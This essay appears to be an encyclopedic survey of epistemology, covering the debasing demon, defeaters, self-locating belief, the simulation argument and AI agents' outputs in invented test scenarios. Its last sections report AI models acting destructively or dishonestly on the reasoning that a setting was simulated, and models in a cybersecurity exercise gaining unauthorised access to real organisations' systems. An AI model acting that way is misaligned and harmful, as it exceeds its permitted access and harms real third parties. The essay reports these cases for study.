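Vicki responds sensibly to misleading experiences, but in a 2010 paper Jonathan Schaffer imagined a demon who leaves people's experiences accurate and interferes with how they respond to them. Suppose Norma is looking at a real duck in the ordinary park. The demon makes her believe, on a blind guess, that there is a duck, while it seems to her that she believes it because she can see one. Schaffer calls him the debasing demon because he changes what her belief is based on. Bondy and Carter explain in *The Basing Relation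 and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* that he threatens knowledge through the requirement that a belief have a proper basis, not the requirement that it be true.

The debasing demon can undermine even beliefs that the deceiving demon cannot make false. Descartes held that no demon could make him wrong about being a thinking thing, but a debasing demon could make him believe even this merely as a guess.

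Tana points out that implicit bias is roughly a case of being wrong about why you believe something. A manager may sincerely think she rated an applicant poorly because of his references, when the real reason was his accent.

Philosophers say that a person with a good reason for a belief has propositional justification for it, even if she bases the belief on something else. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of the defendant's guilt, but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes him, has this kind of justification, although her belief itself is unjustified. Norma seems to be in the same position, because she can see the duck but that is not why she believes it is there. Tana argues that Norma lacks even propositional justification, because an experience is not available to her as a reason if the demon always prevents her from using it. This argument is more persuasive if the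 demon controls her whole life than if he interferes for one afternoon.

Schaffer presented the demon as a threat to all our knowledge. His argument seems to require that if Norma knows something, she can also know that her belief has a proper basis, and many philosophers think this demands too much. Earl Conee argues in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015) that a debasing demon is possible but adds nothing to the case for scepticism. He thinks memory, perception and inference to the best explanation support the view that our beliefs usually have proper bases. Tana replies that the demon could also have debased our belief in that view.

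Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible. In one of their arguments, a person bases her belief on a reason if she believes it is a good reason for that belief. Norma believes her experience is a good reason to think there is a duck, so her belief is based on her experience, whatever the demon does. But this account of basing also seems to rule out mistakes like the biased manager's, which is a reason to doubt it.

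If the demon is possible, internalists have to decide whether the relation between a belief and its basis can affect justification. If it can, the debased Norma differs from the ordinary Norma in a way relevant to justification, and her belief can be unjustified. Internalists who count only what a person can discover by reflection cannot appeal to this difference, because both women would conclude on reflection that they are relying on their eyes.

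Simple reliabilism implies that Norma's guesses are justified if the demon ensures that most of them are true, just as wishful thinking is justified when a demon grants wishes.

The table compares the cases using a perceptual belief, such as the belief that there is a duck on the pond. The reliability column also shows what simple reliabilism implies about each case.

| Believer | Is the belief true? | Reliably formed where she is? | Justified on home-world reliabilism? | Justified on Bergmann's theory? | Justified on internalism? | Knowledge? |
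|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicki, envatted yesterday | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifelong brain that arose by chance, if its words refer to the program | Usually | Yes | Yes | No, because it has no design | Yes | Perhaps |
| Human being in a lasting, detailed simulation, if Chalmers is right | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Norma, looking at the one real duck among decoys | Yes | Depends on how we describe the process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many say no |
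| Woman whose machine copies her real surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Norma, debased | Yes | Only if most of her guesses are true | No | No | Depends on whether the basis of a belief counts | No |

The last two rows assume that the machine and the debasing demon have only just started to interfere. If Chalmers is wrong about the simulation, most of the verdicts on Vicki also apply to the person inside it. The exception is home-world reliabilism, whose verdict then depends on whether her thoughts get their content from the simulation or from the world where her ancestors lived.

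## Suspecting that one's surroundings are fabricated

Vicki has no reason to think that anything is wrong. Now suppose a park ranger warns Norma that someone has put a drug in the café's coffee that makes people hallucinate ducks. Norma has just had a cup. The computer gives Vicki the same experiences, so she also seems to remember drinking the coffee. Both women should now be less confident that there is a duck on the pond.

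Most theories in this dispute agree about that, since they make exceptions for defeaters. Norma can therefore lose her justification even though the duck is real and her eyesight is fine. She would lose it even if the ranger were joking, as long as she had no reason to suspect a joke.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false. The ranger would have given Norma one by saying that all the ducks had left for the winter. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the basis of a belief is not a good guide to its truth. The warning about the coffee is undercutting because it does not indicate whether there is a duck on the pond. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) mention a simpler example, in which you are certain of the time until you learn that your watch is broken. Learning this removes your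 reason for favouring the time on the dial without giving you a reason to favour any other.

Evidence that Norma is in a vat would also be undercutting, since there might still be a duck on a pond outside the laboratory. But it would be much harder to deal with than the warning about the coffee, which she can check by asking a visitor who drank tea. If she is in a vat, the computer would also produce the visitor and anything else she could consult.

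Evidentialists can easily explain defeat: Norma's total evidence no longer supports her belief. Simple reliabilists cannot explain it this way, because the ranger's warning does not change how reliable her eyesight is. This is why Goldman added his condition about other reliable processes that the believer could have used. Norma fails this condition if she ignores the ranger, as Jones did when he ignored his parents' story about amnesia.

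Beddor objected in 2015 that this condition also counts processes that have nothing to do with reasons for doubt. In a version of his example, Norma is very good at predicting what Peter Unger, who defended scepticism in the 1970s, would advise people to believe, and she would follow his advice if she thought of it. Unger would have advised her to suspend judgement about the duck. She therefore has a reliable process available that would have led her to give up her belief, so Goldman's condition implies that the belief is unjustified. But she has not thought about Unger, and her ability to predict his advice is no reason to doubt that there is a duck. A reliabilist could count only processes that respond to evidence against the belief, but would then have to explain what evidence is.

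### The possibility of deception and evidence for it

Unger's advice would rest on the possibility that Norma is mistaken, which existed before she met the ranger and exists for everyone. The ranger's warning is different because it gives her reason to think a mistake is more likely than she had thought.

Nick Bostrom (2025) makes a similar distinction in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. If the universe is infinite, it may contain a few brains in vats, so perhaps nobody should be absolutely certain of not being one. But he thinks we have no ground for serious doubt as long as such brains are a small enough proportion of all brains and nothing specific suggests that we are among them.

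Probability theory makes it possible to say how much doubt a piece of evidence should produce. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds of deception after the evidence = odds of deception before it × likelihood ratio

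The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if one is deceived, divided by the probability of getting it if one is not. If the evidence is equally probable in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds of deception do not change.

Suppose that on Friday someone Norma has every reason to trust tells her what a laboratory will do that night. It will choose one in every hundred residents of her town at random, move them to vats while they sleep, and feed them exactly the experiences they would otherwise have had. On Saturday Norma seems to wake up, walk to the park and see a duck on the pond. She would have had this experience whether or not the laboratory picked her, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds of being in a vat are still 1 to 99. If the laboratory had planned to take every second resident, her odds would be 1 to 1. Looking at the pond more carefully wouldn't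 change her odds, since she would see the same thing in either case.

We can use the earlier figures to work out how confident she should be about the duck. On those figures, taking experience at face value leads to a true belief 95% of the time in the park and 1% of the time in the vat.

| | Laboratory takes 1 in 100 | Laboratory takes 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in a vat before she looks | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
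| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Odds of being in a vat after she looks | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
| Credence that she is in a vat | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Credence that there is a duck | 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.94 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.48 |

With a base rate of one in a hundred, Norma can still reasonably believe that there is a duck, but she may no longer know it. Many philosophers deny that you can know your lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, and Norma is in a similar position. With a base rate of one in two, she should neither believe nor disbelieve that there is a duck. The same is true of any resident, whether the laboratory left them alone or they are now in a vat.

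### When appearances do count

If the two situations sometimes produce different experiences, the ratio need not be 1. Suppose that on any given morning a computer fault makes something flicker in one vat out of twenty, while tired eyes produce the same effect in one ordinary person out of a thousand. If Norma sees the duck flicker, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50. With a base rate of one in a hundred, her odds of being in a vat rise from 1:99 to 50:99, or a probability of about one in three. If she sees no flickering that morning, the probability falls slightly, from 1% to about 0.95%.

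People sometimes tell Bostrom that they have noticed glitches in reality. He is sceptical, because hallucination, misremembering and fraud would produce some reports like these even if nobody lived in a simulation. And anyone capable of simulating conscious people could probably stop them from noticing anomalies, or edit their brains afterwards. If so, such reports are about as likely whether or not we live in a simulation, so they should hardly change anyone's mind.

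The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that ordinary experience is evidence that we are not in a simulation. He argues that most programs that could simulate a person's surroundings would produce experiences that are poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic than ours. Schwarz rejects the objection that whoever runs the simulations would want them to be coherent, because he thinks we are not entitled to assume that anyone runs them, or anything about what such people would want.

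His argument does not help Norma on Saturday, because she knows that the laboratory copies ordinary experience exactly. It matters for someone who has no idea how a deceiver would work, because that person has to consider every kind of deception that might be going on, and most of them may be clumsy.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Norma's credence of 0.01 came from a random draw she knew about in advance, but Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) involves no draw. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages. The message tells him that the Force has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences, including reading this message, are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's.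 If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Dr. Evil might reason that he is safe on the moon and does not care what happens to duplicates, but Dup would reason the same way and be wrong.

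This follows from Elga's principle of Indifference, that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it specifies who and when you are as well as what the world is like. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals' situations are indistinguishable from the inside.

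Without the requirement that they belong to the same possible world, Indifference would imply that Norma should always have been as confident that she was a brain in a vat as that she was in the park, which Elga considers absurd. He distinguishes two kinds of sceptical hypothesis. The first implies that the world is very different from what you believe, such as that nothing exists except a single deluded brain. You can reasonably give it very little credence even if your evidence does not rule it out. In the second, the world is as you believe it to be, but you are not where you thought you were in it. Indifference does not allow you to favour your usual opinion over a hypothesis of this second kind.

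Elga credits Hartry Field with a story that belongs to the second kind. A maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that a program is feeding them the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is sure that some of the brains have experiences indistinguishable from his own, he should wonder whether he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should think he probably is.

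### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga defends the principle with a simpler case. While Al sleeps, researchers create a duplicate of him, and the next morning both wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and that the researchers toss during the night. It has no effect on the duplication, so it should not affect how confident Al is that he is Al. When he wakes up, there are four possibilities, since the coin landed heads or tails and he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credences:

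1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he was Al, or it landed tails and he was the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and by the third, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 0.9, each gets 0.45. "Heads and Al" gets one ninth of 0.45, or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate".

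| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third claim is controversial. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, and put the other into a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the situation the third claim describes. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin since the night before, so his credence in heads should still be 10%.

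Elga rejects the objection that the person who wakes up should trust his memory of being Al and so be confident that the coin landed heads. If that were right, Al could predict the evening before that whoever woke up would be relieved to have escaped the coma, although there was a 90% chance that Al would not escape it. We should normally trust our memories, but other beliefs can defeat that trust. For example, not remembering anyone tickling you in the last five minutes is usually a good reason to think that nobody did, but it is no reason at all if you are sure that you would have forgotten by now. Similarly, the person who wakes up knows that he would remember being Al whether or not he was Al, so this memory is no guide to who he is.

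Elga is somewhat uncomfortable with where his principle leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his and each due for torture if it *did* surrender. He would then be confident that he was one of those brains, so he would not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

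### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player faces risk because she does not know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a case of uncertainty, since nobody has a comparable reason to give it a definite probability. Weatherson represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities rather than a single number.

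In his view, Dr. Evil is uncertain whether he is Dup. The symmetry between the two means that Dr. Evil should have the same attitude to both hypotheses, but that attitude need not be a credence of 0.5. He could give each hypothesis a range of credences from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1.

Weatherson rejects Elga's treatment of the coma case for the same reason. He compares Al with Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses in a race, but knows that Mack has rolled a fair die and bet on the horse with that number. Her credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and since she has no definite credence about the horse, she should no longer have one about the die. Similarly, when Al wakes up in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. His credence in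 heads should therefore become as vague as his opinion about who he is. He has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson denies that this justifies leaving it at exactly 10%.

Weatherson's other main objection concerns infinity. Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on everyone's left leg in invisible ink. Indifference requires her to give every number the same probability. Any probability above zero would make the total exceed 1, so each number must get zero. But then the total is zero, although she is certain that she has some number. Dr. Evil adds that everyone is immortal, that he wipes their memories every fifty years, and that he records the number of wipes on their right legs. If Morgan learned that her left number was 57, she would be sure that her right number was larger, because only finitely many numbers are 57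 or less. For the same reason, if she instead learned her right number, she would be sure that her left number was larger.

Weatherson takes this as good evidence against the principle but not as a proof. Some mathematicians accept such results for infinite cases, and an ordinary duplicate in a laboratory raises no such problem. The point about uncertainty applies to every case, but how much it matters in practice depends on how wide the range of admissible credences is. If Dr. Evil's lowest admissible credence that he is Dup is 0.2, the threat of torture may still be a sufficient reason to surrender, but if it is 0, the threat might give him no definite reason to do so.

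Both sides also assume that Norma's evidence consists only of how things appear to her, which an externalist can reject. As Weatherson notes, if evidence consists of what a person knows, someone who knows that she has hands has evidence that she is not a bodiless brain. Under the odds rule, Norma's likelihood ratio in the park is then 0, not 1. But this helps her only if she still knows that she has hands after hearing about the laboratory's draw. If she no longer knows it, her evidence is only how things appear, and the ratio is 1 again.

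Norma's case doesn't depend on Indifference, because the laboratory picked its victims at random and she knew beforehand what proportion of people were picked. Weatherson can therefore agree that she faces a risk.

### Bostrom's formula

In 2003 Bostrom used an estimate of how common simulated people are to argue about our own situation. He calls a civilisation posthuman if it has developed the technologies that already seem physically possible, including the power to simulate its ancestors in enough detail for them to be conscious. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, define the terms of his formula as follows:

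- *p* is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman.
- *N* is the average number of times that a posthuman civilisation simulates its entire ancestral history.
- *H* is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

For each civilisation there are then on average *H* people outside simulations and *pNH* people inside them. The fraction of people with human experiences who live in simulations is:

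f = pNH ÷ (pNH + H) = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and each of these runs a thousand simulations, *pN* is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. Bostrom thinks a posthuman civilisation could easily run an astronomical number of simulations, so the fraction is close to 1 unless hardly any civilisations become posthuman or hardly any of those are interested in simulating their ancestors. He adds a restricted principle of indifference, on which people who know this fraction but cannot tell whether they are simulated should use it as their credence that they are. He concludes that either civilisations like ours almost never become posthuman, or posthuman civilisations almost never run such simulations, or we almost certainly live in one, but he does not claim to know which.

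The formula contains a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki correct. It uses the same *H* for all civilisations, but those that run simulations might have had far fewer people. Imagine that 1,000 people live in one civilisation, which dies out, and ten live in another, which simulates its history ten times. Half of the civilisations become posthuman, so *pN* is 5 and the formula gives 83%. But there are 100 simulated people and 1,010 others, so the right figure is 9%. They propose two corrections, one of which is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor.

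The other correction is to count only people at our stage of history, and it requires that we have no defeater. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an imaginary example of one. Suppose we learned that civilisations always create simulations within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants have not created their own within a few years. We have had such processors for decades without being able to simulate our ancestors, so this would be evidence that we do not live in a simulation.

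### Arguments that undermine their own evidence

Bostrom's estimate of *N* depends on observations, such as those that support our theories about the physical limits of computers. If we live in a simulation, these observations may be evidence only about the simulated world. We therefore seem to have less reason to accept the argument's premises as it makes us more confident that we live in a simulation.

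Bostrom replies that if we live in a simulation, then the world outside it permits simulations, and one of his three possibilities is true. If we do not, he argues, then our observations are accurate and his original reasoning applies. Either way, we can accept that one of the three is true without first deciding whether to trust our observations.

Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, objects to the simulation argument's odd assumption that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but not about what we ourselves are physically made of. Birch thinks this combination might be reasonable in unusual circumstances, but that we are not in them.

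Dr. Evil's circumstances may be of the unusual kind. If he fills his battlestation with brains, he believes they exist because he remembers creating them, and someone might object that this memory also shows that he is not one of them. Elga replies that Dr. Evil can trust the memory as evidence that the brains exist, but not as evidence that he isn't one. The brains have copies of Dr. Evil's memories, so the memories are accurate about what happened to Dr. Evil, whoever has them. We would need a similar reason to think that anyone simulating us had copied the laws of physics accurately, but we do not know how such people would go about it.

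In the later paper *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), Elga considers whether a conclusion that casts doubt on its own evidence can be stable. His example is a cosmological theory on which you are probably a Boltzmann brain. If astronomical observations lead you to believe this theory, you should doubt that anyone made them, so you seem to lose your reason for believing it. Elga compares this with a case of unreliable vision and concludes from a simple probabilistic model that the threat of instability is an illusion.

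An invented example shows how this is possible. Norma opens a letter from her optician that appears to say that her eyesight is too poor for reading letters. If that is true, she may have misread it. Before opening it, she gave poor eyesight a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The chance that the letter would look like this to her is 50% if her eyesight is poor and 1% if it is good, because opticians sometimes make mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 50, so her odds of having poor eyesight are now 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. She has no reason to alternate between trusting and doubting the letter, because the calculation uses only how it looks to her, not what it says.

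But such arguments may not always work. The philosopher David Wallace separates primary evidence, which directly supports a theory, from proximal evidence, which consists largely of records and testimony about the primary evidence. He argues that if a theory implies that our memories are inaccurate, the evidence that seems to favour it doesn't really support it. The odds rule suggests why. If you are a brain that formed by chance, your apparent memories of astronomy also formed by chance, and they could just as easily have favoured a different theory. The theory therefore gives you no reason to expect memories that favour it, whereas poor eyesight does make Norma's experience of the letter more likely.

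The same test applies if Norma first reads about the laboratory in Saturday's newspaper. Suppose the story is true and the laboratory took half the town. If its computer shows the story to everyone in a vat, Norma's credence that she is in a vat should be 0.5. But if the laboratory always keeps such news from its victims, she can conclude from reading the story that she is in the park.

### What a suspicious subject may still believe

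If Norma knows that the laboratory took half the town, she cannot justifiably believe that there is a duck on the pond, but many of her other beliefs can still be justified. She can believe that she *seems* to see a duck, since this is true whether she is in the vat or in the park. She can also believe that two and three make five, and that if there is a duck on the pond, then there is a bird on it.

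Her logic and arithmetic are safe because the laboratory changes only people's experiences. They would not be safe if she suspected a device like the one that scrambled Connie's memory mid-calculation, or a God who makes people go wrong whenever they add two and three. Such a suspicion is particularly hard to deal with because she would have to decide how seriously to take it using the very reasoning she suspects is faulty.

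She can also be confident in the conditional belief that if she is really in the park, there is a duck in front of her. Given that she is not in a vat, the probability that there is a duck on the pond is still 0.95, whether the laboratory took 1 or 99 of every 100 residents. She can act on this belief, for example by keeping her dog on its lead in case the duck is real.

Sometimes two conditionals lead to the same conclusion, as in Bostrom's reply. If Norma is in the park, she learned about ducks by seeing them, and the same is true if she arrived in a vat last night, so there are ducks either way. Her other memories are equally safe, because the laboratory did not alter them.

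Someone who suspects that she has always been in a vat cannot use this reasoning, because her memories would come from the same source as her present experience. She can rely only on logic, how things appear to her, and conditional claims, unless Chalmers is right that a lasting simulation would contain its own objects, such as ducks.

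## AI outputs produced in invented test scenes

AI developers regularly do something like what the laboratory did to Norma's neighbours. They place a system in a test setting, an environment built to observe it, where the people, firms and events may be invented. The system may then produce statements about someone who does not exist, based on records that would convince a careful reader. Theories of justification disagree about such statements much as they disagree about Vicki's belief, although it is unclear whether an AI system has beliefs at all, while Vicki certainly does.

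### Whether an AI system has beliefs

Most of these systems rely on a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions, while an agent uses one to carry out a task in several steps, with tools for reading files, running programs or sending messages.

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense. On this view, a chatbot has a model of what people write but no model of the world they write about. Telling it to answer truthfully only adds more words for it to process. Without beliefs, it cannot know anything. It also cannot be sincere, because sincerity means saying what one believes.

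Magnus considers a possible counterexample, a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello. Researchers found evidence that it represented the positions on the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot, which learns from every kind of text, could have at most a model of the board inside its model of discourse. But a representation of a board seems to be about a board wherever it is stored. The argument also fits chatbots better than agents. In one of Magnus's examples, a chatbot assured a lawyer that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access. An agent with the right tools could check them. Its output would then depend on more than the text it learned from, though this would not show that it has beliefs.

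Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present AI systems have no mental states, without claiming to be certain. Most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, so on those accounts a system without mental states cannot testify. Bell therefore proposes to model AI systems as human testifiers, treating them as if they were people to work out, for example, when to rely on what they produce. Functionalists are more open to the idea of AI beliefs because they hold that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in a system's workings, and a state of a computer might play that role. Bell lists Cappelen and Dever (2025) among the philosophers who are optimistic about present systems.

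If an AI system has beliefs, it is also unclear whether they belong to the Assistant character or to the underlying model. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) describe two hypotheses discussed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On the first, a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant, whose beliefs we can describe in roughly human terms. On the second, the underlying model is itself an agent playing the Assistant. An actor playing a detective can accuse a character of murder without believing the accusation, and on the second hypothesis an AI system might do the same. Looking inside the model may not resolve the question. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate an internal state, alter it and measure the effects without being able to express its content in human terms.

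We can measure how reliable a system's output is without answering these questions. A thermometer has no beliefs, but we can count how many of its readings are correct, and we can count a system's true statements in the same way. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models approximate the justification reliabilists describe, because they reliably pass on information that people have already established. Hila also argues that they lack reflective justification, which requires understanding the reasons for a claim.

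An agent's statements can also fit or fail to fit the records it has read. Both main standards in the dispute about Vicki, reliability and fit with the evidence, therefore apply to outputs. Calling an output justified then means that it meets the standard a theory sets for beliefs. Blame is harder to apply to an AI agent, since it requires something that can be responsible for what it does.

A reader's justification for believing an output is separate from any justification the agent has. A researcher who knows that a firm is invented has no justification for believing an agent's accusation against its manager, however convincing the records. An accountant in a real firm may be justified in believing a similar accusation because she knows that such reports are usually right, even if the agent has no beliefs.

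### A report about an invented manager

Suppose researchers invent a firm called Larkfield Tools and ask an agent to check its accounts. They plant a ledger entry for a £40,000 transfer to an account ending in 4471, and a staff list that gives this as the account of a manager named Helen Marsh. They add an email from her address asking the bookkeeper not to mention the transfer. The agent reads all three and writes a report. The table compares the report's statements with the same statements made about a real firm with accurate records.

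| Statement | In the test setting | In the real firm |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger contains an entry for £40,000 to account 4471 | True | True |
| The staff list gives that account as Helen Marsh's | True | True |
| According to the records, the money went to Helen Marsh | True | True |
| Helen Marsh moved £40,000 to her own account | False or empty | True |
| The firm has £40,000 less than it should | False or empty | True |

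The first three statements are about files that exist on the researchers' computer, while the last two are about a person and a firm that don't exist. Some philosophers call such statements false because nothing fits the description. Others say a sentence with a name that refers to nothing expresses no complete thought, much as Evans held about thoughts of a duck that isn't there. The statement about Marsh may still be true in the story, as it is true in Conan Doyle's stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, but an auditor's report is supposed to be true of the world.

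Chalmers's argument about lasting simulations does not help here, because the Larkfield files contain only a line of text about a transfer, and nothing moved between accounts. Even if the researchers had built a simulated bank with changing balances, the agent's words would still come from texts by people who dealt with real money and real managers. If those words mean anything, they presumably mean what ours do, so the agent is more like Vicki after one night in the vat than like a brain that has always been in one.

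Vicki reasons soundly from a misleading perception, whereas the agent reads the files correctly but goes wrong when it infers from them what somebody did.

### What the theories imply about the report

Suppose that records like these are right about the manager in 95% of real cases and never in a test setting. Under simple reliabilism, justification depends on how reliable a process is in the agent's own environment. Reading files is reliable in the test setting, so the statement about the ledger is justified. Inferring people's conduct from records is not even conditionally reliable there, unlike Vicki's inference from a duck to a bird, so the statement about Marsh is unjustified.

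Defenders of the excuse view agree that the statement about Marsh breaks a norm, whether the norm requires reliability or knowledge. On Williamson's account, whether the agent has an excuse depends on what someone disposed to comply with the norm would have done. A careful auditor might have written that the records point to Marsh and asked the bank for confirmation before accusing her. If the records had been stronger, the auditor would have accused her too. We can make this comparison even if the agent is not the kind of thing that can be blamed, although "excuse" is then only a figure of speech.

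Indexical reliabilism doesn't apply here without adjustment, because Sosa and Comesaña contrast our world with merely possible ones, and the test takes place in our world, on an ordinary computer. We would have to replace "actually reliable" with something like "reliable here", as in the case of Mr Anderson. An accountant who uses such agents in real firms could then truly call the statement about Marsh justified, while a researcher speaking about the test setting could truly deny it. They could agree on every fact about the agent and still give opposite verdicts, so the theory is awkward to use when they must decide together whether the agent made a mistake.

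On the function view, whether the statement about Marsh is warranted depends on the conditions in which the agent's way of handling records acquired its function. If it acquired that function by getting things right in real firms, the statement is warranted for the same reason as Vicki's belief about the duck.

| Theory | "The ledger contains this entry" | "Helen Marsh moved the money" |
|---|---|---|
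| Simple reliabilism | Justified | Unjustified |
| Excuse view | Justified | Unjustified, but excusable if a careful auditor would have written the same |
| Indexical reliabilism | Justified | Depends on who is assessing it |
| Function view | Justified, if the agent's way of reading files has the function of getting them right | Depends on where its way of drawing conclusions from records acquired its function |

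The theories differ only on whether an agent has warrant for beliefs that go beyond what the files contain. They would differ much less about an agent that reported the files' contents and left open whether they were accurate.

### Which process, and measured where

According to Magnus, it makes no sense to give a single truth ratio for chatbots. The ratio depends on the chatbot, the adjustments engineers make to it, the topic, and the exact wording of the question. This is another case of the generality problem, with more possible ways to describe the process that produces a belief.

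Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. The closest counterpart in an AI system is the computation inside the model, but the same model may write poems, answer tax questions and check accounts. We would learn little about the Larkfield report from the model's overall ratio of true to false outputs.

Including the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions, defines the process more narrowly. One prompt might ask for the name of whoever took the money, and another might ask the model to separate what the records contain from what they suggest. The same model would probably make fewer unsupported accusations with the second prompt. Tools also change the process. In a real firm, an agent that could ask the bank about the transfer would catch some inaccurate records. In the test, asking would help only if the researchers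 had not also invented the bank's replies.

Even with the model, prompt and tools fixed, we can group the statements in different ways. Suppose the Larkfield report contains 15 true statements about files and five false ones about people and money. If one process, "reporting on accounts", produced all 20, its truth ratio is 75%. If a separate process produced each sort of statement, the ratios are 100% and 0%. Comesaña proposes identifying the process as "believing this on the basis of that evidence". This supports the second grouping, which seems right, because the two sorts of statement rest on different evidence.

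The ratio of true accusations to all accusations also depends on the reference circumstances, meaning the settings in which we count them. Suppose the agent makes an accusation like the one against Marsh 1,000 times, 900 of them in test settings and 100 in deployment, which is real use with real consequences. None of the 900 is true and 95 of the 100 are, so 9.5% are true overall. If we used the overall figure, an accusation in a real firm would become unjustified merely because the developer had run many tests elsewhere. An accountant deciding whether to believe the agent needs the deployment figure for the version, prompt and tools she uses.

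### Training as a source of function

Graham allows that trial-and-error learning can produce functions, and language models go through something similar. In a stage called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that many of its training environments are simulations or involve no contact with the real world.

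Applied to such a model, the function view has a surprising consequence:

1. The normal conditions for a way of working are those in which it had the effects that explain why it persists.
2. The agent's way of handling business records persists because it scored well in simulated tasks.
3. Therefore, simulated tasks are its normal conditions.
4. Deployment differs from simulated tasks in relevant ways, so it is abnormal.

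The invented firm would then correspond to Norma's park and the real firm to Vicki's vat. Suppose the agent uses a method that is right 95% of the time in real firms and correctly reports that a real manager moved money. The report is true and reliably produced, but it lacks Graham's second grade of warrant, which requires normal conditions.

It may lack the first grade as well. If the scoring rewarded an agent for naming the culprit the task's author intended, the method persists because it picks the culprits authors intend, not because it leads to truths. Its function then isn't to produce true statements, so like Tess's eyesight it provides no warrant anywhere. Reading files correctly is different, because a simulated task contains real files and the agent can be right about them. So training in invented firms could support warrant for statements about files but not for statements about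 people.

The second premise is open to doubt. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about real firms, and this may have shaped how it handles records more than reinforcement learning did. Use can also affect which models developers keep. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5 and chose one partly because its employees found it much more usable.

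A critic could also reject the fourth premise. On Burge's account, relevantly similar conditions also count as normal, so a real firm may qualify if its ledgers look just like simulated ones. A theory based on design rather than selection gives a different answer. Developers use simulated tasks to prepare a model for deployment, much as flight simulators prepare pilots to fly aeroplanes. If Plantinga's design plan can come from a human designer, the normal environment is the one the developers had in mind, which is deployment rather than the test setting.

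Anthropic makes a more modest suggestion, about causes rather than functions. Because so much training is simulated, its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and wrote that this was acceptable because the setting was simulated, which it was. The rate fell during training, so it is not obvious that training rewarded this reasoning. But this bias would explain how a system could treat something real as part of a test, the opposite of the mistake made by the agent at Larkfield Tools.

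### Reality treated as a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each case, a model was doing an exercise that involved finding a secret on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access.

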